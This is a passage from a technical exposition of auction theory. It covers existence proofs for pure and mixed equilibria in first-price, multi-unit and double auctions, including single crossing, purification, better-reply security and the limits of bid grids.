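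The steps can be very uneven, though. If values go up to a dollar and bids are in whole cents, a bidder bids 47 cents for values between about 92.15 and 95.92 cents, 48 cents for values between about 95.92 and 96.08 cents, and 49 cents for values above that.

### Where the convexity comes from

The general proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the lists of steps. These lists form a closed and bounded set of finite dimension, and the set is convex because the average of two increasing lists is increasing. We average the steps rather than the bids because the average of two bids may not be on the grid. For example, bids of 1/8 and 2/8 average to 3/16, which the seller does not accept, whereas steps at 0.1 and 0.3 average to a step at 0.2.

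Many lists may be best responses to the other players' lists. Suppose the rival always bids 3/8. A bidder with a value below 3/8 then gets zero from each of the bids 0, 1/8 and 2/8, so it makes no difference at which values below 3/8 the bid steps up from 0 to 1/8 or from 1/8 to 2/8. Kakutani's theorem requires the set of best responses to be convex, and Athey uses single crossing a second time to prove that it is.

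Let $w$ and $y$ be two lists that are best responses, and let $z$ be an average of them. Suppose $z$ assigns bid $m$ to some value $v$ that is not at a step. We need to show that $m$ is a best bid for $v$. If $w$ or $y$ also assigns $m$ to $v$, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise one of them assigns a higher bid and the other a lower one, because if both were higher or both lower, the average would be too. Say $w$ assigns the higher bid. Since $z$ uses $m$ over some range of values, at least one of the two lists uses it as well. There are two possibilities:

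- *$w$ uses $m$ for some values below $v$.* At those values, $m$ is at least as good as the lower bid that $y$ assigns to $v$. By the first part of single crossing, this is still true at $v$. The lower bid is a best bid for $v$, so $m$ is too.
- *$y$ uses $m$ for some values above $v$.* If $m$ were not a best bid for $v$, the higher bid that $w$ assigns to $v$ would be strictly better than $m$ there. By the second part of single crossing, it would also be strictly better at the values above $v$ where $y$ uses $m$, but $m$ is a best bid at those values.

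The remaining condition is that the best responses have a closed graph. A bidder's payoff may jump when the bidder's own bid changes, but not when a rival's step moves slightly. If the rival's values are uniform, moving a step by 0.01 shifts a probability of 0.01 from one bid to the next, so the chance of winning with any given bid changes by at most 0.01. This would fail if any one of the rival's values had positive probability, because moving the step past that value would shift all of its probability.

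Kakutani's theorem now gives a profile of lists that are best responses to each other. In Athey's model, the bidders can differ in their distributions of values, their attitudes to risk and their reserve prices, meaning the lowest bid the seller will accept from each of them.

Athey also proposes finding equilibria by solving for the steps numerically. In her trials, repeatedly replacing every list with the best response to the current lists did not appear to converge. Moving only part of the way toward the best response worked for a number of examples, as did standard methods for solving nonlinear equations.

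### Why continuous values make randomizing unnecessary

In the auction with bids in twelfths, where values are 0 or 1, a high type bids 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12 with probabilities of about 0.191, 0.470 and 0.338. Suppose we spread the high value evenly between 0.99 and 1, and the low value evenly between 0 and 0.01. The high types can now use a staircase strategy, in which the 19.1% with the lowest values bid 1/12, the next 47.0% bid 2/12 and the rest bid 3/12. The steps are at values of about 0.9919 and 0.9966.

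A rival faces the same probability of each bid as before, but nobody randomizes. Economists call this purification because small differences in the bidders' values replace the random draw. These strategies are not quite an equilibrium, since each high bidder was indifferent at a value of exactly 1 and now has a slightly lower value, but no type can gain more than about 0.0006 by deviating.

Athey's theorem implies that an exact pure equilibrium with slightly different steps also exists. As the intervals shrink to points, the shares of high bidders making each bid must approach 0.191, 0.470 and 0.338, because the original auction has only one equilibrium.

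Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into an equivalence. They start from an auction with independent discrete values and spread each value over an interval of length $\delta$. A monotone pure profile of the new auction gives mixed strategies for the original one: a bidder with a given value makes each bid with probability equal to the share of that value's interval on which the profile assigns that bid. If no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in the pure profile, then no type can gain more than $\varepsilon + \delta$ in the mixed one. The extra $\delta$ arises because changing a value by $\delta$ changes the payoff from a bid by $\delta$ times the chance of winning, so the difference between the payoffs from two bids changes by at most $\delta$.

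In the other direction, they cut a continuous distribution into short intervals and move the probability of each interval to its lower end. They then take a monotone mixed equilibrium of the discrete auction and divide each interval among the bids in proportion to each bid's probability, with the lowest bids first. This gives a pure strategy that is again within $\delta$ of equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium must be monotone because otherwise the pieces would not form a nondecreasing step function.

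Results about one kind of auction carry over to the other through the equivalence. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* showed that finding an approximate pure equilibrium with continuous values and subjective priors is PPAD-complete. This gives Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues another proof that the mixed-equilibrium problem for discrete values is in PPAD. They also use the equivalence to obtain the symmetric monotone equilibrium behind their approximation scheme. They prove existence for continuous values with Kakutani's theorem, then let $\delta$ go to zero.

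Continuous types do not always remove the need to randomize. Athey describes a version of matching pennies by Radner and Rosenthal in which Player 2 pays Player 1 a dollar if their coins match, and nothing otherwise. The players' types, $t_1$ and $t_2$, do not affect payoffs and are uniformly distributed over the triangle $0 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le 1$.

This game has no pure equilibrium. Every type of either player can guarantee an even chance of a match by tossing a coin, so in equilibrium almost every type of Player 1 must expect exactly half a dollar whichever side they show. A player of type $t_1$ knows only that $t_2$ is uniform between $t_1$ and 1, so Player 2 must show heads for exactly half of the types in every interval that ends at 1. By subtraction, the same must hold for every interval. No pure strategy with well-defined probabilities can satisfy this, because any set of types with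 positive length almost completely fills some short intervals.

If the types were independent, each player could show heads for types below ½. Earlier purification theorems, including Milgrom and Weber's, start with a mixed equilibrium and replace its random draws, so they need types that are independent, or independent given some common factor. They also require that each player's payoff not depend directly on the others' types. Athey's proof doesn't start from a mixed equilibrium and can handle some correlation. But it needs single crossing, which matching pennies lacks because when Player 1's strategy is monotone, Player 2 wants a strategy that runs in the opposite direction.

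### Affiliated values

Correlation can also make a monotone strategy unattractive in an auction, as in the earlier example with values of (0, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0). Affiliation, which requires that high values tend to occur together, excludes such cases.

To see how affiliation leads to single crossing, let $H(b; v)$ be the chance of winning with a bid of $b$ for a bidder whose value is $v$. The chance now depends on $v$ because the bidder's own value is evidence about the others'. For two bids $b < b'$ below the value, the ratio of the expected payoffs is

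$$\frac{v - b'}{v - b} \times \frac{H(b'; v)}{H(b; v)}.$$

The first factor rises with $v$. If values are affiliated and the rivals' strategies are monotone, the second factor never falls. So if the ratio is at least 1 for some value, it is at least 1 for every higher value.

For example, suppose two bidders have low or high values, with the earlier probabilities of 0.4 for each equal pair and 0.1 for each unequal pair. The rival bids 0 with a low value and 1 with a high one. Bidding 1 instead of 0 raises a low-value bidder's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.9, a factor of 2.25, and a high-value bidder's chance from 0.1 to 0.6, a factor of 6.

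Athey's existence theorem covers first-price auctions with affiliated private values, provided that bidders are not too fond of risk. It also covers some auctions in which a bidder's value depends on the others' information, including those with independent types and those in which the object is worth the same to everyone and each bidder sees a separate noisy estimate of its value. In the latter case, bidders must be risk-neutral or risk-averse. For affiliated types and interdependent values in general, Athey proved existence only for two bidders and left open the case of three or more bidders who are not alike. Reny and Zamir (2004) later gave conditions for a monotone equilibrium in that case.

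Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2025) point out that for affiliated private values, Athey's theorem requires a density that is positive everywhere. If some combinations of values never occur, $H(b; v)$ can be zero, and single crossing can fail. In their example, bids can be 0, ¼ or ½, and nobody may bid above their value. Half the time, both values are between ¼ and ⅜. Otherwise, the first bidder's value is between ⅜ and ½ and the second's is between ⅞ and 1. The second bidder bids ¼ if their value is between ¼ and ⅞, and ½ if it is higher.

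With a value of 5/16, the first bidder knows the rival will bid ¼. A bid of ¼ ties and earns 1/32 on average, so it is strictly better than a bid of 0. With a value of 7/16, the first bidder knows the rival will bid ½. Bids of ¼ and 0 both lose, so ¼ is no longer strictly better. This violates the second part of single crossing, although the first part still holds.

Such gaps are unavoidable when we spread discrete values over short intervals, and filling them with a thin layer of probability can destroy affiliation. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each low with probability ¼ and high with probability ¾. The pair with the first bidder's value in the gap and the second's low has density roughly proportional to $\gamma$, the density of the thin layer. The pair with the first bidder's value low and the second's high has density roughly proportional to 3/16. On the same scale, taking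 the higher of each bidder's two values gives a pair with density $\gamma$, and taking the lower gives a pair with density 1/16. Affiliation requires the product of these last two densities to be at least as large as the product of the first two, but $\gamma/16$ is less than $3\gamma/16$.

The 2025 proof does without the second part of single crossing by assuming that the density is piecewise constant, meaning that it is constant on each of finitely many boxes. Athey's argument needs that second part only when a lower bid $b$ and a higher bid $b'$ are both best bids for $v$ and we have to show that the bid $m$ between them is too. With a piecewise constant density, almost every such $v$ lies in a short interval of values where $b$ and $b'$ are both still best and the chances of winning, $H$ and $H'$, do not change. Throughout this interval,

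$$(v - b)H = (v - b')H'.$$

Two straight lines that agree on an interval have the same slope, so $H = H'$. Then $bH = b'H$, so $H$ is zero because $b$ and $b'$ differ. The best payoff is therefore zero, and bidding $m$ also achieves it, since $m$ does not exceed the bidder's value.

The best responses are again convex, so a monotone pure equilibrium exists for affiliated private values with a piecewise constant density. Spreading discrete values over intervals produces such a density and keeps the values affiliated. The discrete auction with affiliated values therefore also has a monotone mixed equilibrium. If the prior treats all bidders alike, there is an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy.

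### Several units and non-convex best responses

When a seller has several units of a good, a bidder's type may be a list of values, one for each additional unit, and a bid is a list too. *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) extends Athey's theorem to types and actions with several dimensions. One list is higher than another if it is at least as high in every entry. The theorem requires single crossing and quasi-supermodularity, which means that if raising some entries of an action is worthwhile, it is still worthwhile after the player raises other entries. McAdams used the theorem to give the first proof that a pure equilibrium exists in uniform-price auctions where bidders want several units, have independent types and may have values that depend on each other's information.

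Athey and McAdams had to prove that sets of best responses are convex. Reny (2011) showed in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* that this step is unnecessary. A fixed-point theorem by Eilenberg and Montgomery requires only that the sets be contractible, meaning that each can be shrunk continuously to a point while staying within the original set. A plus sign, for example, is not convex, but it is contractible because we can pull its four arms in to the center.

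It is easy to prove that the set of monotone best responses is contractible. Let $\bar{s}$ be the highest one, let $s$ be any other, and suppose that types lie between 0 and 1. For a cutoff $c$, consider the strategy that follows $s$ for types below $c$ and $\bar{s}$ for types above it. Every type still chooses one of its best actions, so this is a best response. It is monotone because $\bar{s}$ is never below $s$. As $c$ falls from 1 to 0, the strategy changes continuously from $s$ to $\bar{s}$, because no single type has positive probability.

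This argument does not use single crossing. That condition only helps guarantee that a monotone best response exists, and one can exist without it. Reny cites his work with Zamir, where the bidders in a first-price auction have different sets of allowed bids and even the first part of single crossing fails.

The new method also allows sets of strategies that are not convex. In one of Reny's examples, a player can choose (1, 0), (½, ½), (0, 1) or (1, 1). None of the first three actions is higher than another, but (1, 1) is higher than all of them. A monotone strategy therefore uses one of the three for types up to some cutoff and (1, 1) for types above it. For each of the three, the possible cutoffs form a line segment, and the segments meet at the strategy of always choosing (1, 1). The set of monotone strategies is shaped like the letter Y, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply directly.

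Types with positive probability may still have to randomize. Reny gives each of them a random number between 0 and 1 that doesn't affect payoffs, and treats each pair of type and number as a new type. A monotone pure equilibrium of the new game is a monotone mixed equilibrium of the original game, in which only the types with positive probability randomize.

Reny's main applications are multi-unit auctions with risk-averse bidders. In a uniform-price auction of two units, the price of each unit is the third-highest bid. Suppose a bidder's rival bids 6 for a first unit and is equally likely to bid 6 or 4 for a second. The bidder can bid more than 6 for both units and win both at 6 each. Or she can bid more than 6 for the first and less than 4 for the second, and win one unit at a price of 6 or 4. Let her utility be the square root of her surplus.

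| Her values | Utility from winning two units | Average utility from winning one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6.9 | √1.9 ≈ 1.378 | (√1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.366 | Two units |
| 10 and 6.9 | √4.9 ≈ 2.214 | (√4 + √6)/2 ≈ 2.225 | One unit |

When her value for the first unit rises, she lowers her bid for the second. She now has more surplus, so she cares less about the uncertain price and more about the chance of getting the first unit cheaply. Single crossing therefore fails if we call one type higher than another whenever none of its values is lower. McAdams later found a uniform-price auction with risk-averse bidders that has no monotone pure equilibrium under this ordering.

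Reny's solution is to change which types count as higher. With two units, a type with values $(t_1', t_2')$ counts as higher than $(t_1, t_2)$ if $t_1' \ge t_1$ and

$$t_2' - t_2 \ge \alpha\,(t_1' - t_1).$$

The number $\alpha$ is zero for a risk-neutral bidder and increases with how much the bidder's marginal utility can vary. The value of the second unit must therefore rise enough to outweigh the effect of the first. In the table, it does not rise at all, so neither type counts as higher than the other.

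Single crossing holds with this ordering. Reny proves that, for independent types and any finite grid of bids, a pure equilibrium exists in which higher types never bid less for any unit. The theorem assumes that the seller serves tied bidders in a random order. It also excludes trivial equilibria, in which one bidder bids very high for every unit and everyone else bids zero.

Quasi-supermodularity can also fail in a discriminatory auction, where winners pay their own bid for each unit. Winning a second unit adds more utility when the first was expensive, which is one reason to bid high for the first. That reason disappears if the bidder raises the second bid to the full value of the second unit, because winning that unit then adds nothing. Reny proves existence for private values when each bidder has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their aversion to a given gamble does not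 depend on their existing surplus. In that case, if one list of bids is best for a type and another is best for a higher type, taking the larger bid for each unit is also best for the higher type, which is enough for the theorem.

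## A first-price auction in which any bid is allowed

If the seller accepts any amount, bids can rise smoothly with values instead of in steps, but an equilibrium is harder to guarantee. In an example from Reny's 2020 review, two risk-neutral bidders have independent values distributed uniformly between 1 and 3. Each may bid any number from 0 to 4, and a fair coin breaks ties.

We can find an equilibrium of this auction directly. Suppose the rival bids $(v+1)/2$ with value $v$. A bid of $b$ between 1 and 2 then beats every rival whose value is below $2b-1$, so it wins with probability $b-1$. A bidder with value $v$ expects

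$$(v-b)(b-1),$$

which is largest at $b = (v+1)/2$. Bids below 1 never win, and a bid above 2 costs more than a bid of 2 without winning more often. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid $(v+1)/2$.

This calculation works because the two bidders are alike. Reny and Zamir note that there are no such closed-form formulas when bidders differ, so economists start from conditions that an optimal bid must satisfy. This analysis is vacuous if no equilibrium exists, a possibility that existence theorems rule out.

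### The jump at a tie

As in the earlier example with bids of 6 and 6.01, a bidder's payoff jumps at a tie. A bidder who values the item at 2 and faces a known bid of 1 gets nothing by bidding less than 1, ½ on average by matching it, and almost 1 by bidding slightly more.

Nash's theorem does not apply, because there are infinitely many bids. Glicksberg's theorem and Milgrom and Weber's both require continuous payoffs.

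Nash's 1950 proof uses the continuity of payoffs to show that a limit of best responses is a best response. In this auction, payoffs can be discontinuous. If one bidder always bids $1 + 1/n$ and the other always bids 1, the first bidder's expected payoff, averaged over values, is $1 - 1/n$. This approaches 1 as $n$ grows, but in the limit the bidders tie at 1 and the first bidder's expected payoff is only ½.

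In that case, one bidder's loss is the other's gain, but Reny's example shows that both bidders can lose at once. Each bidder bids $1 - 1/n$ if their own value is at most 2, and 1 if it is higher. The table shows one bidder's expected payoff for each combination of low and high values, each of which has probability ¼.

| Own value | Rival's value | Payoff for a given $n$ | Payoff when both always bid 1 |
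|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1/4 + 1/(2$n$) | 1/4 |
| Low | High | 0 | 1/4 |
| High | Low | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| High | High | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| **Average** | | 5/8 + 1/(8$n$) | 1/2 |

For every $n$, a bidder with a high value beats a rival with a low value. At the limit, a coin toss determines which of them wins, so the object sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. Each bidder has an even chance of having a high value, and they lose more from this change when their value is high than they gain when it is low.

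### Payoffs that a player can secure

In *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, Reny (1999) found a condition that replaces continuity. A player can *secure* a payoff at a profile if one of their strategies gives at least that payoff even when the others deviate slightly from the profile. In the auction, a rival who deviates slightly from always bidding 1 may bid a little more or less, and occasionally bid something quite different.

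A game is *payoff secure* if, at every profile, each player can secure their current payoff minus any positive amount, however small. The auction is payoff secure because a bidder can raise each bid that is below their value slightly, without exceeding the value, and lower any bid above the value to the value. The raised bids beat all the bids that the old ones tied with, even if those bids move slightly, and the bidder loses only the small increase in price.

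Suppose a sequence of profiles converges to a limit profile and the players' payoffs also converge. *Reciprocal upper semicontinuity* requires that if one player's payoff at the limit profile is below the limit of that player's payoffs, another player's must be above. Leo Simon introduced this condition in 1987 for games in which payoffs jump because customers or voters move from one player to another. The auction violates it because both bidders' payoffs drop from 5/8 to 1/2 at the limit profile.

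*Better-reply security* is weaker than those two conditions together. Let $x$ be a profile that is not an equilibrium, and let $u^*$ be any limit of the players' payoffs along profiles that approach $x$. Better-reply security requires that some player $i$ can secure a payoff strictly above $u_i^*$ at $x$.

To see why the other two conditions imply it, suppose first that some player $i$'s payoff at $x$ is above $u_i^*$. By payoff security, this player can secure almost the whole payoff at $x$, and so more than $u_i^*$. If there is no such player, nobody's payoff jumps up at $x$. By reciprocal upper semicontinuity, nobody's payoff jumps down either, so $u^*$ is the list of payoffs at $x$. Since $x$ is not an equilibrium, someone has a better reply and can secure almost as much as it yields.

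In the example, $u^*$ is 5/8 for each bidder. Suppose one of them always bids 9/8 instead. The average gain from winning is 2 − 9/8 = 7/8. If the rival's strategy is close enough to always bidding 1, the rival bids less than 9/8 with probability at least 6/7, and the bidder expects at least

$$\frac67 \times \frac78 = \frac34.$$

This is more than 5/8, so the example is consistent with better-reply security even though both payoffs jump down. Reny's 1999 paper proves that a large class of first-price auctions is better-reply secure.

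The paper's main theorem is that a better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium if its strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own strategy. To apply this to an auction, we treat each distributional strategy as a single pure strategy. These strategies form a compact convex set, and payoffs are linear in them. Bidders may randomize their bids in the resulting equilibrium.

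A game by Maurice Sion shows that, without better-reply security, a game can lack a pure equilibrium even when its strategy sets are compact and convex and its payoffs are quasiconcave. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 by choosing 0 when Player 2's number is at most ½, or by choosing 1 when it is above ½. Otherwise nobody pays anything. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because Player 2 could avoid paying by switching if Player 1 wins, and Player 1 could win by switching if not.

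To test the condition, suppose Player 1 chooses 0 and Player 2's number falls toward ½. Both payoffs stay at zero, so their limits are also zero. Player 2 can never get more than zero. Player 1 cannot secure more than zero with a single number, because choosing 0 fails if Player 2's number is slightly above ½ and choosing 1 fails if it is not. With mixed strategies, the game resembles matching pennies, and both players choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability is an equilibrium.

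Approximate equilibria are easier to guarantee. According to Reny's review, a game has an approximate equilibrium for every positive margin if it is payoff secure, its strategy sets are compact and convex, its payoffs are bounded and quasiconcave, and each player's best attainable payoff varies continuously with the others' strategies. A player's best attainable payoff is the highest level they can approach, even if no strategy reaches it. For example, a bidder with value 10 facing a known bid of 6 can get as close to a payoff of 4 as they like. If the rival's bid rises to 6.01, that level falls only to 3.99.

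### A proof that uses Nash's theorem

The review also gives a very short proof of a theorem for mixed strategies. A game has the *finite better-reply property* if, for every mixed profile $m$ that is not an equilibrium, we can give each player a finite list of mixed strategies such that, at every profile near $m$, some player gains by switching to a strategy on their own list. Reny proves that every game with this property has a mixed equilibrium if its strategy sets are compact and its payoffs are bounded and measurable.

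Suppose there were no equilibrium. Every mixed profile would then have a neighborhood and a finite list of strategies for each player such that, at every profile in the neighborhood, some player could gain by switching to a strategy on their list. The set of mixed profiles is compact, so finitely many of these neighborhoods cover it. We combine the lists from these neighborhoods into one finite list for each player. At every mixed profile in the game, some player could then gain by switching to a strategy on their combined list.

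The game in which each player may choose only from their combined list is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. This equilibrium is also a mixed profile of the original game, and no player can gain from it by switching to a strategy on their list. This contradicts the previous paragraph.

The proof does not require continuous payoffs. Suppose each player is limited to a finite list of strategies, such as "always bid 9/8" and "bid half your value". The payoffs are then numbers in a table, and it doesn't matter that ties make the original auction's payoffs discontinuous.

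Better-reply security of the game in mixed strategies implies the finite better-reply property. At a profile that is not an equilibrium, for each possible limit $u^*$ of the payoffs, some player has a strategy that secures more than that player's payoff in $u^*$. The same strategy also secures more than the player's payoff in any limit close enough to $u^*$. The possible limits form a closed and bounded set, so finitely many such strategies are enough for all of them.

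### Finer and finer grids

We can also start with auctions that allow only finitely many bids and let the step between bids shrink. Each of these auctions has an equilibrium. Because the set of distributional strategies is compact, some sequence of these equilibria converges. We must then prove that the limit is an equilibrium when any bid is allowed.

We already know the equilibria on the grid for the auction with values between 1 and 3. If bids must be multiples of ¼, we get this auction by doubling every amount in the earlier one, which had values from 0 to 1 and bids in eighths, and adding 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder bids 1 for values up to about 1.35, 1.25 up to about 1.86, 1.5 up to 2.2, and 1.75 above that. Two bidders tie about 28% of the time. If the step is 0.02 instead, they tie at most 4% of the time. In the limit as the step shrinks to zero, a bidder with value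 $v$ bids $(v+1)/2$ and the probability of a tie is zero.

When we cannot solve an auction, we need an argument to show that ties disappear. Suppose two bidders draw independent private values from continuous distributions and neither bids above their value. As with finitely many bids, an equilibrium under this restriction is still an equilibrium without it.

Suppose that in the limit, both bidders bid exactly $b$ with positive probability. On a fine grid, both must then often bid in a small range around $b$. Only one of them can win when both bid in this range, so at least one bidder loses half or more of these auctions. That bidder could win all of them by raising its bids in the range to just above it.

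For example, suppose each of two bidders bids near $b$ with probability 0.2, always with a value at least 0.5 above $b$. Both do so with probability 0.04, so one of them loses such a contest with probability at least 0.02. If that bidder raised its bids just enough to win these contests, it would gain at least 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 from winning them, and the extra cost would be at most the size of the increase. When the increase needed is less than 0.01, raising the bids is profitable, which is impossible in an equilibrium. The argument also works without a fixed gap of 0.5, because a continuous distribution gives probability zero to the value $b$ itself, so the lost contests always have a positive total worth.

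Ties therefore have probability zero in the limit. Because payoffs jump only at ties, the bidders' payoffs on the grids converge to their payoffs from the limit strategies. If a bidder could gain by deviating from the limit strategies, they could gain almost as much on a fine grid by rounding the new bids up to the next allowed amount. But the grid strategies are equilibria, so no profitable deviation exists in the limit, and the limit strategies are an equilibrium.

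The same reasoning shows that the auction is better-reply secure if nobody may bid above their value. We replace the grid equilibria with any strategies that approach a profile $x$. If bidders tie at $x$ with positive probability, one of them can secure more than their limit payoff by bidding slightly higher. Otherwise, the limit payoffs equal the payoffs at $x$, so payoff security is enough.

### Four uses of the limit argument

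Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved a general theorem of this kind in 1986. By Reny's account, it covered so many economic games that research on discontinuous games took off. It requires that

- each player can approximate the payoff from any pure strategy by randomizing over nearby ones, whatever the others do,
- payoffs jump only on finitely many "diagonals", such as the set where two firms charge the same price, and
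- the sum of the players' payoffs never jumps down at a limit.

Under these conditions, every limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids is an equilibrium. When two firms with the same costs compete on price, customers who switch firms shift revenue from one to the other, so the sum of the profits does not jump.

The last condition fails for a first-price auction with different values and a coin toss for ties. Suppose bidders with values 3 and 1 bid $1 + 1/n$ and 1. Their payoffs add up to $2 - 1/n$, which approaches 2 as $n$ grows. In the limit both bid 1, and the sum is only 1 because the bidder who values the object at 1 wins it half the time. The theorem also requires each strategy to be a number or a finite list of numbers, but when a bidder's value can lie anywhere in a continuum, a strategy is a function from values to bids.

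Bernard Lebrun in 1996, and Maskin and John Riley in 2000, proved that an equilibrium exists in first-price auctions where bidders draw their values from different distributions. Athey used the limit argument to extend the theorem on monotone equilibria from finite grids of bids to first-price auctions in which any bid is allowed.

Any sequence of monotone strategies has a subsequence that converges at almost every value to another monotone strategy, so the equilibrium in the limit is pure. The earlier strategies based on binary digits alternated ever more rapidly and became a random choice in the limit, which monotone strategies cannot do.

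When bidders' values are interdependent, Reny and Zamir choose the grids so that different bidders have only one allowed bid in common, a bid too low to compete seriously for the object. In a two-bidder auction, one bidder could bid an even number of cents and the other an odd number. Serious bids then never tie on any grid, so Reny and Zamir only have to check what happens in the limit.

A limit of grid equilibria is not always an equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues point out that some auctions have equilibria on a grid but none when any bid is allowed. For single-object auctions, they prove that equilibria on their grids approximate an equilibrium of the continuous auction, if one exists.

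In *Existence of Equilibria in Private-Value Auctions*, Govindan and Wilson avoid grids by changing what happens at a tie. In their modified auction, every bidder who makes the highest bid wins a copy of the item. A bidder who matches the highest rival bid then gets the full gain, so they have no reason to bid slightly more. If an equilibrium of the modified auction has no ties, it is also an equilibrium of the original, because the change only makes deviations more attractive. But the modified auction can also have useless equilibria, such as one where everyone bids 0 and wins a copy for free. The method works for correlated private values whose joint density is continuous and positive on a cube, or its counterpart for more bidders.

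### Several units and double auctions

*Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions* (Jackson and Swinkels, 2005) proves that an equilibrium in distributional strategies exists for a wide class of auctions with private values. Bidders may want several units, and the auction may have a reserve price or entry costs. The theorem covers all the standard pricing rules, including first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, and multi-unit auctions in which winners pay their own bids or a uniform price. It is also the first general existence result for double auctions, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices.

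Jackson and Swinkels also prove that the tie-breaking rule does not affect the set of equilibria. Private values help because winning a tie reveals nothing new about what the object is worth to the bidder. A bidder with a positive chance of losing a tie at a price below their value would therefore rather bid slightly more. With interdependent values, a rival's identical bid could be a sign that the object is worth less than the bidder thought.

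Their earlier draft, *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games* (Jackson and Swinkels, 1999), reached this result by first studying an auction in which players also report their private information. The rule for sharing the object at a tie may depend on these reports. Jackson and Swinkels prove that this auction has an equilibrium in which players report truthfully. For a large class of private-value auctions, they then show that ties never occur in the equilibrium, so the special tie-breaking rule is unnecessary.

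In a double auction, it can be trivial to show that an equilibrium exists, because there may be one without trade. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and they trade at the seller's asking price if the buyer's bid is at least as high. It is an equilibrium for the seller always to ask 1 and the buyer always to bid 0. Neither can gain by deviating, since the seller could trade only by accepting a price of 0 and the buyer only by paying 1.

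To obtain an equilibrium with trade, Jackson and Swinkels add an outsider who takes part with a small probability and bids at random. In the example, suppose that with probability $1/x$ an outsider offers a second unit at a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the buyer takes the cheaper offer. A buyer who bids 0 would now miss some good offers, so the buyer's only best bid is exactly their value. A seller with cost $c$ who faces such a buyer expects about

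$$(p - c)(1 - p)$$

from asking $p$, and therefore asks about $(1+c)/2$. The seller and the buyer then trade about a quarter of the time, however unlikely the outsider is. If we let $x$ grow without bound, the outsider disappears but the trade does not.

The general proof must likewise show that the probability of trade does not shrink to zero as the outsider's involvement does. In a corrigendum, de Castro (2006) found a slight error in the inequalities for this step and fixed it by changing the outsider's behavior. The new outsider offers to sell units with probability $1/x$ and to buy units with probability $1/x$, in either case naming the same random price for every unit. Most of the original proof then works without changes, and the theorem still holds.

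### More general conditions for Bayesian games

Better-reply security can be hard to check in a Bayesian game because it involves all the strategies near a distributional strategy. In 2018, Oriol Carbonell-Nicolau and Richard McLean gave conditions that involve only pure plans and actions. As Reny describes their theorem, the action sets must be compact and the prior must meet Milgrom and Weber's density condition. For each combination of types, the sum of the players' payoffs must never jump down at a limit of actions. The game must also be *uniformly payoff secure*, which means that for every pure plan and every positive margin, the player has another pure plan whose payoff falls short by at most that margin, for every combination of types and every choice of actions by the others, even if those actions shift slightly.

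The first-price auction is uniformly payoff secure, since a bidder can again raise each bid slightly without exceeding their value. But as we saw with values 3 and 1, the sum of payoffs can jump down when a coin toss breaks ties. Reny notes that the sum does not jump down if ties go to the bidder with the highest value, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium under this rule. If values have continuous distributions and nobody bids above their value, that equilibrium has no ties, so it is also an equilibrium under a coin toss.

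Reny gives a more permissive theorem for Bayesian games, which extends the finite better-reply property by letting each type choose its own plan from a finite list. The proof is like the one that uses Nash's theorem, but the restricted game now has infinitely many types with finitely many choices each, so it uses Balder's theorem for Bayesian games instead. Reny also cites work by Wei He and Nicholas Yannelis that extends the 1999 theorem to games with asymmetric information, including results for countably many types.

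### Monotone equilibria that survive small mistakes

An equilibrium may include bids that make sense only if the rivals never make a mistake. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, give an example of a first-price auction with whole-number bids from 0 to 8. Bidder 1's value is between 0 and 5, and Bidder 2's is between 7 and 8. In one equilibrium, Bidder 1 always bids 5 and Bidder 2 always bids 6. These strategies are monotone because neither bid changes with the bidder's value. But Bidder 1 can never gain by bidding 5, and would lose money by winning with a value below 5, so a bid of 0 is never worse and sometimes better.

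Now suppose that with probability 0.01, Bidder 2 makes a mistake and picks one of the nine bids at random. If Bidder 1 has value 5, the best bid is 2. It beats mistaken bids of 0 and 1 and ties with a mistaken bid of 2, so its expected profit is 3 × 2.5/900, or about 0.008, while a bid of 5 earns nothing.

A *perfect monotone equilibrium* is a monotone equilibrium in which players still choose best responses when the others make every possible mistake with a small probability. He and colleagues show that the assumptions behind the monotone existence theorems of Athey, McAdams and Reny do not guarantee that one exists. Their example is a game with two players, two actions each and independent types. It satisfies single crossing and has a monotone equilibrium, but no perfect monotone equilibrium.

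Mistakes make a player average over different strategies of the other players, and averaging can destroy single crossing. Suppose that against one strategy, a high action gains 3 for a low type and 1 for a high type. Against another strategy, it loses 2 for both types. Single crossing holds against each strategy. But if the two strategies are equally likely, the high action gains ½ for the low type and loses ½ for the high type, so only the low type wants to choose it.

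He and colleagues therefore assume *increasing differences*, meaning that the gain from choosing a higher action never falls as the player's type rises. An average of such gains also never falls as the type rises. The calculation that established single crossing for first-price auctions with independent private values also establishes increasing differences, whatever mistakes the rivals make.

If actions have several dimensions, such as bids for several units, the theorem also requires supermodularity, which means that raising one part of an action never reduces the gain from raising another. These assumptions guarantee a perfect monotone equilibrium in games with finitely many actions, and in games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs. He and his colleagues then use a separate argument for discontinuous payoffs to prove that perfect monotone equilibria exist in a class of first-price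 auctions, all-pay auctions and price competitions with affiliated types and a continuum of bids or prices.

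## Auctions without an equilibrium and the role of tie-breaking

Suppose an object is worth 2 to Bidder 1 and 1 to Bidder 2, and both know this. In a first-price auction, each may bid any amount from 0 up, and a coin toss breaks ties.

No pair of bids is an equilibrium. If the bids differ, the winner could bid slightly less and still win. If both bid the same amount below 2, Bidder 1 could bid slightly more and win for certain. If they tie at 2 or more, Bidder 2 loses money on average and would rather bid 0.

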